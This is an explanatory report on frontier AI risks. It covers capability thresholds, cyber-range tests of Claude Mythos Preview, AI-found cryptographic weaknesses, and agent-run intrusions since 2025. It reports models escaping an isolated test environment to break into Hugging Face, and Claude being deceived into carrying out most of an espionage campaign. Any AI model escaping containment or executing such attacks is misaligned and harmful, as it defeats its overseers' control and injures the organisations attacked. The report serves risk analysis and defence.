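# Cyber, nuclear and biological risks of frontier AI, and the safeguards proposed for autonomous, self-improving systems

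## Why cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities are singled out

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such models can converse, write code and answer questions across the sciences. With suitable software, they can also work as agents, which use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Most of their capabilities are dual use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a program that finds software flaws can help an engineer repair them or a thief exploit them.

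Since 2023, AI developers and governments have singled out a few AI abilities as dangerous enough to call for special precautions. Nearly every list includes hacking and help with biological weapons. Some include nuclear weapons, usually as part of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), the category for weapons that can cause mass casualties. Many also include a different danger, that AI systems will act with little supervision or speed up the building of their own successors.

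AI can cause harm through misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do damage, or through loss of control, in which the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The key measure for misuse is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the AI than with the means they already had. Developers test for dangerous abilities with written questions, supervised laboratory exercises and attacks on a simulated computer network called a cyber range. Many have also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards.

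A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from a model less likely. A developer may add a classifier, a second model that flags harmful requests or answers so that the developer can block or review them. The developer may also limit who can use the model, protect its trained parameters, or halt training. Most of these measures fail for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can run and alter it.

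### How a danger gets onto the list

At first, developers announced thresholds without explaining how they had chosen them. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute, tried to give reasons in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, a leading developer, and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. He uses "tripwire" to mean the ability named in an if-then promise: if a model can do X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and it delays release or further development until it does.

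Severity is the most important criterion. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $10 billion, or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. He also considers how many people could cause the harm. Few people have the expertise to make a biological or chemical weapon, and even fewer also want to make one. A model that advised as well as a human expert would give that ability to anyone with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money. The model must therefore supply something the attacker lacks, adding to the risks society already faces.

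Another consideration is how much time society would have to respond to the harm. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud, which AI might make far easier. Banks would respond to the early cases with better detection, perhaps before the losses grew very large, whereas a pandemic would leave no time for such a response. He also lists practical conditions, including that somebody can design a test for the capability and that it might emerge fairly soon.

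This exercise produced six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for hacking, one for persuasion and one for AI that does AI research. None concerns nuclear capabilities. Karnofsky thinks the case for including hacking is probably weaker than some of the others. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack did an estimated $10 billion of damage, and many years pass without anything comparable, whereas estimates of the losses from COVID-19 run to trillions.

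OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses similar criteria with a higher threshold. The company tracks a danger most closely if the route to harm is plausible, tests can measure the ability, and the harm is severe, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be "net new", meaning it was not possible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. NotPetya would fall far short of the severity threshold. But OpenAI has another reason to track hacking, because a model that could get past the company's own isolation and monitoring would weaken its control over every other danger.

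### The list since 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023), an early proposal for dangerous-capability tests, gave cyber operations, manipulation through conversation and instructions for terrorism as examples of such capabilities. In October 2023, *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the first AI Safety Summit, sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, loss of control and wider harms to society. That month OpenAI formed a team to prepare for four dangers, including AI systems that copy themselves and adapt without help.

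Governments settled on a shorter list at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* (2024), 27 nations and the European Union agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. The UK government announced separately that sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

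Twelve companies had published such policies when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in China, reports tests of 18 models in seven areas, including deception by models and collusion between agents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers the company's regulatory duties and uses its own headings. The latest list comes from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, which named five priority threats in September 2026, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*.

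| List | Biological or chemical | Hacking | Nuclear | Persuasion or disinformation | Autonomy, self-improvement or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, October 2023 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| OpenAI, October 2023 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nations at Seoul (UK government), May 2024 | yes | no | no | only as a way to evade oversight | yes |
| Karnofsky, December 2024 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
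| OpenAI, April 2025 | yes | yes | for research only | no | yes |
| Shanghai laboratory, July 2025 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Twelve company policies (METR), December 2025 | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12, one as malware only | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Turing Institute (Qazinform), September 2026 | yes | yes | no | yes, as democratic instability | yes |

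Biological weapons appear on every list, and hacking is missing only from the Seoul list. Persuasion appears on some lists and not others, for a reason that has little to do with what models can do. In mid-2025 the Shanghai laboratory found that most of its models had crossed an early-warning line for persuasion and that none had crossed the line for hacking. Yet OpenAI had dropped persuasion that April and kept hacking. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company now handles persuasion outside the framework. The reason appears to be the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, traces that requirement to Meta and objects that persuasion could also be irremediable, because people persuaded by an AI system might not want to stop it.

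The nuclear entry is unstable for other reasons. Six of the twelve companies include it only because they adopt the whole CBRN grouping. In 2025, OpenAI demoted it to a set of dangers that the company studies without fixed thresholds. OpenAI says it would consult the US government when responding to a worrying finding, because classified information is involved. A private company may find it hard to test for knowledge that it cannot lawfully hold. Both entries returned in OpenAI's 2026 document, probably for legal reasons. The document's four headings match the systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as listed in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025).

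### What holds an attacker back

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an August 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno pictures an attacker on a ladder below a gate. The rungs are the expertise, money, materials, access and staff the attacker can draw on, and the gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that attacker. AI can add rungs, and the danger depends on which ones are still missing afterwards.

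Hackers are limited mostly by skill and time, and a model can supply both. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, and models have learned from vast amounts of code. Developers then improve them through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for its results. This method suits tasks whose results a machine can check, such as whether a program runs. CSIS reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, carrying out much of the attack by themselves. That supersedes the reassuring Shanghai result of a year earlier. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, though Karnofsky thinks defence may not keep pace in the short run.

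In biology, a model can explain a laboratory procedure and suggest why it failed, but a trained person still has to obtain the materials and equipment and do the work. CSIS cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The researchers were experts with specially adapted models and a well-equipped laboratory, so the experiment is some evidence of what such a laboratory could do with AI, but almost none of what a novice could do.

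Knowledge matters less for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, because the scarce ingredient in a nuclear weapon is fissile material, which no model can supply. AI is more likely to help a state that already has scientists, industry and reactors than a small group that has none of them. Karnofsky counts attacks on a power plant's computers separately, under hacking.

AI removes most of the obstacles in hacking but fewer in biology. The worst past cyberattacks cost billions, while the worst biological outcome could kill millions of people and cost trillions. Ranking risks by likelihood multiplied by severity puts both on the list, hacking mainly because of its likelihood and biology mainly because of its severity.

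### An example with invented numbers

If 1,000 people a year try to carry out a catastrophic attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year, or one every ten years on average. If an AI model raises each person's chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected number becomes 1 a year. Assuming the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a given year rises from about 10 per cent to about 63 per cent. Each attempt would still have a 999 in 1,000 chance of failing, so most individual cases would seem to prove that the model is harmless.

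Even an imperfect safeguard can matter in this arithmetic. If it stops nine in ten attackers from getting useful help, 900 people keep the old chance and 100 have the new one, so the expected number falls from 1 to 0.19 a year.

All of these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The number of people who would try is uncertain and might grow if success came to seem possible. The starting chance of success matters just as much. If it were 1 in 10 million, the same tenfold uplift would raise the expected rate from one success in 10,000 years to one in 1,000 years, and expensive safeguards would be much harder to justify. The damage from each success and the share of attackers a safeguard would stop are also unknown.

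Karnofsky concedes that these risks are hard to estimate, because statistics on past catastrophes do not apply to attacks that nobody could mount before. He suggests using forecasts by expert panels, historical cases, explicit models like those for the cost of carbon emissions, and trials in which a human expert advises novices, to measure how much an equally good AI adviser would help. When he wrote, no such analysis had led to an in-depth public report on any of his six tripwires.

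### The case for safeguards in advance

The argument from these dangers to safeguards on autonomous, self-improving systems runs as follows.

1. Some capabilities suffice for mass harm if anyone, or any system, uses them to that end.
2. Autonomy removes the person who would otherwise have to choose the harm and carry it out.
3. Self-improvement can carry a model past a capability threshold between two tests.
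4. Protections must therefore be in place before the model reaches the threshold.

Tests are the most direct evidence on the claim about capability, though they can't settle it. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. If the model fails, that is good evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability. Passing is weaker evidence that it has the ability, because a controlled trial differs from a real attack. But no harder test would then be available, so Karnofsky would have developers act as if the model might well have the ability.

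The claim about autonomy is plausible when it comes to labour. A plot needs willing, competent and discreet people, and any of them can refuse, make a mistake or tell someone. An AI agent that does the work of several people reduces the number needed. However, an AI system won't necessarily choose to cause harm just because no human is making the decision. According to the UK government paper, a system can reduce human control by its own actions only if it is disposed to do so and able to succeed against countermeasures, and experts disagree about how likely that combination is. A human attacker can still supply the harmful intent, and autonomy then makes misuse easier, so the argument does not depend on loss of control.

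Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same, with less and less human work. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the top research teams had no more than a few hundred people each, and that a model able to do their work could add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more. One sign that a model has reached OpenAI's highest self-improvement threshold is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. At that rate, a developer that tested every three months would face fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace between tests. It could test more often, and many frameworks set an early-warning level below the dangerous one, but this protects only if the model improves by less than the gap between the two levels before the next test.

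A weaker form of this claim does not depend on AI systems improving themselves. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) argues that many potential risks have not emerged yet but could do so quickly. The UK paper notes that nobody can reliably predict which abilities a larger model will gain.

The conclusion also assumes, though the numbered steps don't say so, that protections take longer to build than the warning lasts. If a cheap fix could follow within days, developers could reasonably wait for evidence. Karnofsky lists a danger only if protecting against it would be slow or costly. His examples of such protections are models that refuse dangerous requests whatever the user tries, security that stops determined thieves from stealing the parameters, and a reliable way to detect models that seek power on their own. A developer that believes it has done enough can present a safety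 case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Dread, evidence and the search engine

A sceptic could argue that people list the risks they dread, so agreement among the lists proves little. This objection has some merit. Karnofsky drew his fields from earlier proposals. Chin, who finds the grouping of catastrophic risks in the literature fairly subjective, chose three of his own six because developers already test for them. OpenAI credits Meta for some of its own criteria, and because companies borrow from one another, their lists are not twelve independent judgements.

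However, a list based on dread alone would be different. Nuclear weapons would have the most secure place on it, but their place on the actual list is among the least secure. About 70 per cent of entrants in OpenAI's public contest on catastrophic misuse stressed persuasion, yet the company later removed persuasion from its main list.

The objection is stronger when it concerns search engines and textbooks. If these already supply what an attacker needs, a model that repeats it adds no danger. The UK government paper said in 2023 that studies did not yet control for web search, so it remained unclear whether frontier models added anything. Developers have tried to build the comparison into their thresholds. An early version of Anthropic's policy measured added risk against search engines and textbooks, and OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the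 tools available in 2021. The year is fixed because a developer that compared each model only with the previous one might never record a large increase, even if many small increases added up to one.

Later studies compare people using AI with people who have only the internet, and the results differ by task. In one that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the internet-only group's odds of writing a feasible virology protocol. In a laboratory study of 153 people, which tested mid-2025 models, AI had no significant effect on whether participants completed a multistage task. On this evidence, the objection is much weaker for written advice but still applies, at least for those models, when a novice must carry out the laboratory work.

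## Tests of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

Evaluators can test hacking more directly than biology, because attacking a simulated network takes much the same work as attacking a real one but harms nobody. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, ran such tests on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April but not released to the public.

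### What Anthropic claimed

Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Anthropic said the model was exceptionally good at finding hard-to-detect bugs that people had overlooked. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit to gain access or control. Attackers especially prize zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including zero-days.

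Anthropic said it restricted access to the model because of the danger. Quinn writes in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the company suggested the model was too dangerous for public release and that reining it in would take a coalition of large technology companies. Anthropic announced such a coalition, Project Glasswing, along with the model. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes the project as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI laboratories and other companies.

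A developer that calls its own model dangerous is also advertising how capable it is, so it matters who supplied the evidence. A blog post, *AI cyber capabilities cross the 32-step attack line*, points out that the claim of thousands of vulnerabilities rests mostly on evidence from Anthropic, with little public detail. The count also doesn't show how many of the flaws are serious or how many an attacker could exploit. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that XBOW, a security company, confirmed the narrower claim that the model analyses code well. According to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments wanted independent verification of the rest. The institute had been testing AI models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare the model with its predecessors.

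### How a cyber range works

The institute used two kinds of test. In one, the capture-the-flag challenge, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It also completed more than 85 per cent of the easier "apprentice" challenges, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that other frontier models did about as well on those.

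Each challenge tests one skill, but an intruder in a real company has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. A cyber range tests the whole chain. Evaluators link computers into a network like a small company's and leave weaknesses in them. They give the model a foothold on the network and a goal. The model issues a command, reads the response and chooses what to do next, without human help, until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The evaluators then count the steps it completed.

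The institute's main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance, in which the intruder learns what is on the network, to full takeover. The institute estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours. It allowed the models up to 100 million tokens per run.

Models that perform similarly on single challenges can differ widely on a range, because small differences in reliability compound over a long chain of steps. If a range has 32 equally hard steps and one failure ends the run, a model that succeeds at 96.3 per cent of steps would finish about 30 per cent of its runs (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). A model that succeeds at 98.4 per cent would finish about 60 per cent. A failed step matters less in real runs, since the model can try it again, but small gains in reliability still add up.

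### The results, and what ten runs can establish

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview's three complete runs were 32 steps each, so its other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

In May the institute tested a checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model that was newer than the April one. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The new checkpoint was also the first model to finish the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*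 describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs physical machinery. The April version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

These scores are rough because each is based on only ten runs. The last column of the table gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for each result, calculated with the exact binomial method and assuming the runs are independent.

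| Model | Range | Runs finished | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |

The rise from 3 to 6 completed runs is weak evidence that Mythos Preview improved on this range. Three completions in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). If the two versions were equally able, chance alone would split their nine completions by a gap of three or more about 37 per cent of the time. The first completion of "Cooling Tower" is further evidence of improvement.

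A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 83 per cent. This assumes that failures have no consequences, but on a real network a failed attempt may alert someone.

The institute did not test the model on well-defended networks. Its ranges had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and models were not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts. The evaluators also told the model to attack and gave it network access. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own, once someone had gained access to them. It could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Help Net Security reported that the model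 "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", which goes further than the evidence because the institute had not tested it on any.

The scores could also be too low. Performance was still rising when the models reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better. The Hugging Face break-in also suggests that AI agents can break into a real company's systems, though it involved different models. The institute is building harder ranges with monitoring and active defences. By September it had also tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra.

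### How fast the length of tasks is growing

The institute tracks progress with a measure it calls the cyber time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. The evaluators assign each task the time a human expert would need. They timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. They then run a model on all the tasks and estimate the task length at which it would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. The figure is based on how long tasks take a human expert, so the model may take more or less time.

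In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, which means growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. A model's horizon would take 40 months to grow from 16 minutes to about eight and a half hours at the earlier rate, and just under two years at the later one.

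Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well above both trends. The suite contains six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once the institute lifted its token limit. Because these scores are close to the maximum the suite can measure, the institute can tell that the two models beat the trend, but not by how much. It said in May that it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

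The institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens a task for this measure, a fortieth of what it allows on the ranges. The limit understates what the models can do, but without it they succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon. Few experts have timed themselves on the six longest tasks, and each estimate rests on a small number of models. The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, equivalent to growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software engineering. This similar result makes it less likely that the trend comes from the institute's choice of tasks, though both sets of tests leave out most of the obstacles a defended network would add.

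### Weaknesses in cryptography

These tests all concern flaws in particular computer systems, but in 2026 AI models also helped to find weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography, which software depends on even when it has no bugs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The other works on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher, that scrambles the data fewer times than the full version does. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave the US government and industry partners advance copies of the paper.

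Two more disclosures came within a week at the turn of December. The first concerned post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published standards for these methods in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

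On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, based on work with unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind the two standards "asymptotically" faster than earlier methods, meaning that its advantage appears only as keys grow very large. Anthropic says the algorithm is far slower than existing attacks at the key sizes people use, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

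NPR reports in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that three independent researchers who had reviewed the paper called the attack completely impractical, because the quantum computer it requires would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) says that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. A review group of cryptographers expected others to improve the attack soon, and saw the main question as whether any improvement could make the actual standards easier to break. Anthropic said the work had lowered its long-term confidence in the structured type of lattice that both standards use.

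The second disclosure is probably more serious, and the public knows much less about it. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secret communications and intercepts those of other countries, warned of discoveries that AI companies had reported privately. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* discussed the warning alongside the lattice papers. But a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, quoted a US official as saying that the warning concerned a different discovery.

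OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed this in a joint statement on 5 December. Researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name the affected methods or explain how they found the weaknesses. The flaws are probably in older methods for exchanging keys and signing messages, because the companies recommend moving to the post-quantum standards that replace those methods.

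The NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which handle intelligence, military command and classified data, to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It asked them to list everything that depends on cryptography, require post-quantum methods in new purchases, and make sure they could switch algorithms later. It gave priority to the signatures that protect firmware, the software built into a device, because these signatures may be hard or impossible to update after purchase. Owners should isolate and monitor any systems they could not fix at once, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. Under the existing, slower timetable, new commercial equipment for these systems must support post-quantum methods from 2027, and older systems that cannot run them are due for removal by 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA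 to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*.

On the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They expected such AI capabilities to spread, including to criminals and hostile states, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

Outsiders cannot check how serious the weaknesses are, and both the companies and the agencies have reasons to choose their words carefully. The companies' actions are better evidence. They had planned to move their own systems to new cryptographic methods several years from now but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, an expensive change they would be unlikely to make if they thought the findings trivial. The new methods include the lattice-based ones that Anthropic now trusts a little less. The review group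 therefore recommends hybrids, which combine schemes built on different mathematics so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers and defenders can both use hacking ability, and which side gains more depends partly on speed. Defenders start with some advantages. They usually have the source code, they can search it before releasing a program, and one repair can protect every user. Chris Lentricchia of Sweet Security, quoted on longform.social, argues that faster progress in attack can also help defenders detect threats and automate their responses. The AI Security Institute says defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models.

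However, an attacker needs only one flaw that works, and a repair protects nobody until people install it. Small, weakly defended organisations, the kind most like the institute's ranges, are likely to be among the slowest to install repairs. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, says in remarks quoted on longform.social that the advances are already creating real risks for organisations with weak defences, though he adds that the tools also help security teams. People have already used AI agents in real attacks. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* combines the institute's results with work on small open-source models and on how quickly attackers exploit flaws, and concludes that the industry can no longer treat the danger as theoretical. If small models that anyone can run are enough for some attacks, restricting the best model will not prevent those attacks.

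Supporters of early access for defenders assume that the flaws already exist and that other developers will soon build models able to find them. Giving only defenders access would allow them time to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Releasing the model to everyone would let attackers exploit flaws that slower defenders had not yet repaired, while withholding it entirely would leave the flaws in place until other developers' models could find them.

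It is uncertain how long a head start early access gives defenders. GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview's April score on "The Last Ones" by May, so by that measure Anthropic's lead lasted about a month. The defenders' head start may have been longer, because a rival can also restrict its own model, and because completing a range is a different skill from finding new flaws in well-tested software, which matters most. Early access helps only the organisations that receive it, and the advantage ends if someone steals the model. OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026). That is enough against ordinary attacks but not against espionage by states.

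The case for looking early is stronger in cryptography, because defenders need years to replace a broken method. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that attempts to break cryptography with the best AI models should be encouraged, since only such attempts can make people trust it more. OpenAI and Anthropic cite another cryptographer, Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The NSA may disagree. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to suspend this research, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The agency did not immediately respond to AFP.

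A suspension would make sense if thieves were likely to take the findings before defenders could act on them, but it would be a mistake if adversaries were close to finding the same weaknesses themselves. Nobody outside the governments and companies involved can judge which is more likely. Moving to new encryption methods protects only future messages. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and anything they have copied will stay in the old encryption.

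## Attacks carried out with AI agents since 2025

Tests on simulated networks show what a model can do when nobody is defending, but evidence of how people will choose to use it comes from real attacks. Much of the public information about these attacks comes from security companies and from the developers whose models the attackers used, and each sees only part of an attack.

In the summer of 2025, people still directed the AI closely. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. That autumn, Anthropic reported an attack in which the AI did most of the work.

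### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. It broke into "a handful" of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

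Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Once a person had named a target, Claude explored the network, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. At its busiest, it carried out several operations a second, faster than any human team could.

People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. But people had also built the software that divided the campaign into small tasks, and they had deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic based its estimate on the volume and pattern of activity, so the figure does not measure how difficult each part was or how much the campaign depended on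 it.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders have little evidence with which to check this account. Anthropic did not name the victims, estimate the losses or explain why it blamed a Chinese state group. It also did not publish technical indicators, such as the network addresses the intruders used, which would have let other defenders search for the same group. AI CERTs, a vendor that writes about AI security, says some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation. Anthropic could see only how its own model was used, and its report ended by urging security teams to adopt AI for defence, which Anthropic sells. These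 are reasons to doubt the details, especially the percentage, but they cast less doubt on whether an agent can run most of an intrusion, because other investigators have since described similar attacks.

### Nine Mexican government agencies

One of those investigators, the Israeli startup Gambit Security, found that between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into at least nine Mexican public bodies. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the attacker took over hundreds of internal systems and stole 195 million citizen records, about 150 gigabytes of data. The stolen data included tax and voter information, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), and 15.5 million vehicle records, according to Live Science (2026). Mexico has about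 130 million inhabitants, so the 195 million records must include duplicates, companies or people who have died.

AI generated and executed about 75 per cent of the commands run remotely on the agencies' machines, according to TechRadar (2026). The attacker still chose the targets and did part of the work by hand. Gambit says AI substantially shortened the intrusions and attributes the campaign to one person. Live Science describes a small group instead, which matters because the case is most striking as an example of what someone can do alone. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* lists the agencies' outdated security practices as a significant factor in the attack.

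### Students, spies and extortionists

By September 2026, Anthropic was seeing every kind of attacker it investigated work the way GTG-1002 had. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what to take.

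One group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. It stole student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and took citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in South-East Asia. Its agents also searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products, and one search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The students had some expertise, as they were studying computer engineering and one had interned at a security company.

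A Russian-speaking spy, whom Anthropic links to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The spy used AI at every stage, including to revise hacking tools automatically whenever security products detected them. The spy stole, among other things, more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body and the complete development software for a drone's vision system.

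Criminals used the same methods for extortion. Anthropic suspects that one set of attackers belonged to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. These attackers broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) also describes a lone activist who attacked European political parties using stolen access to AI models.

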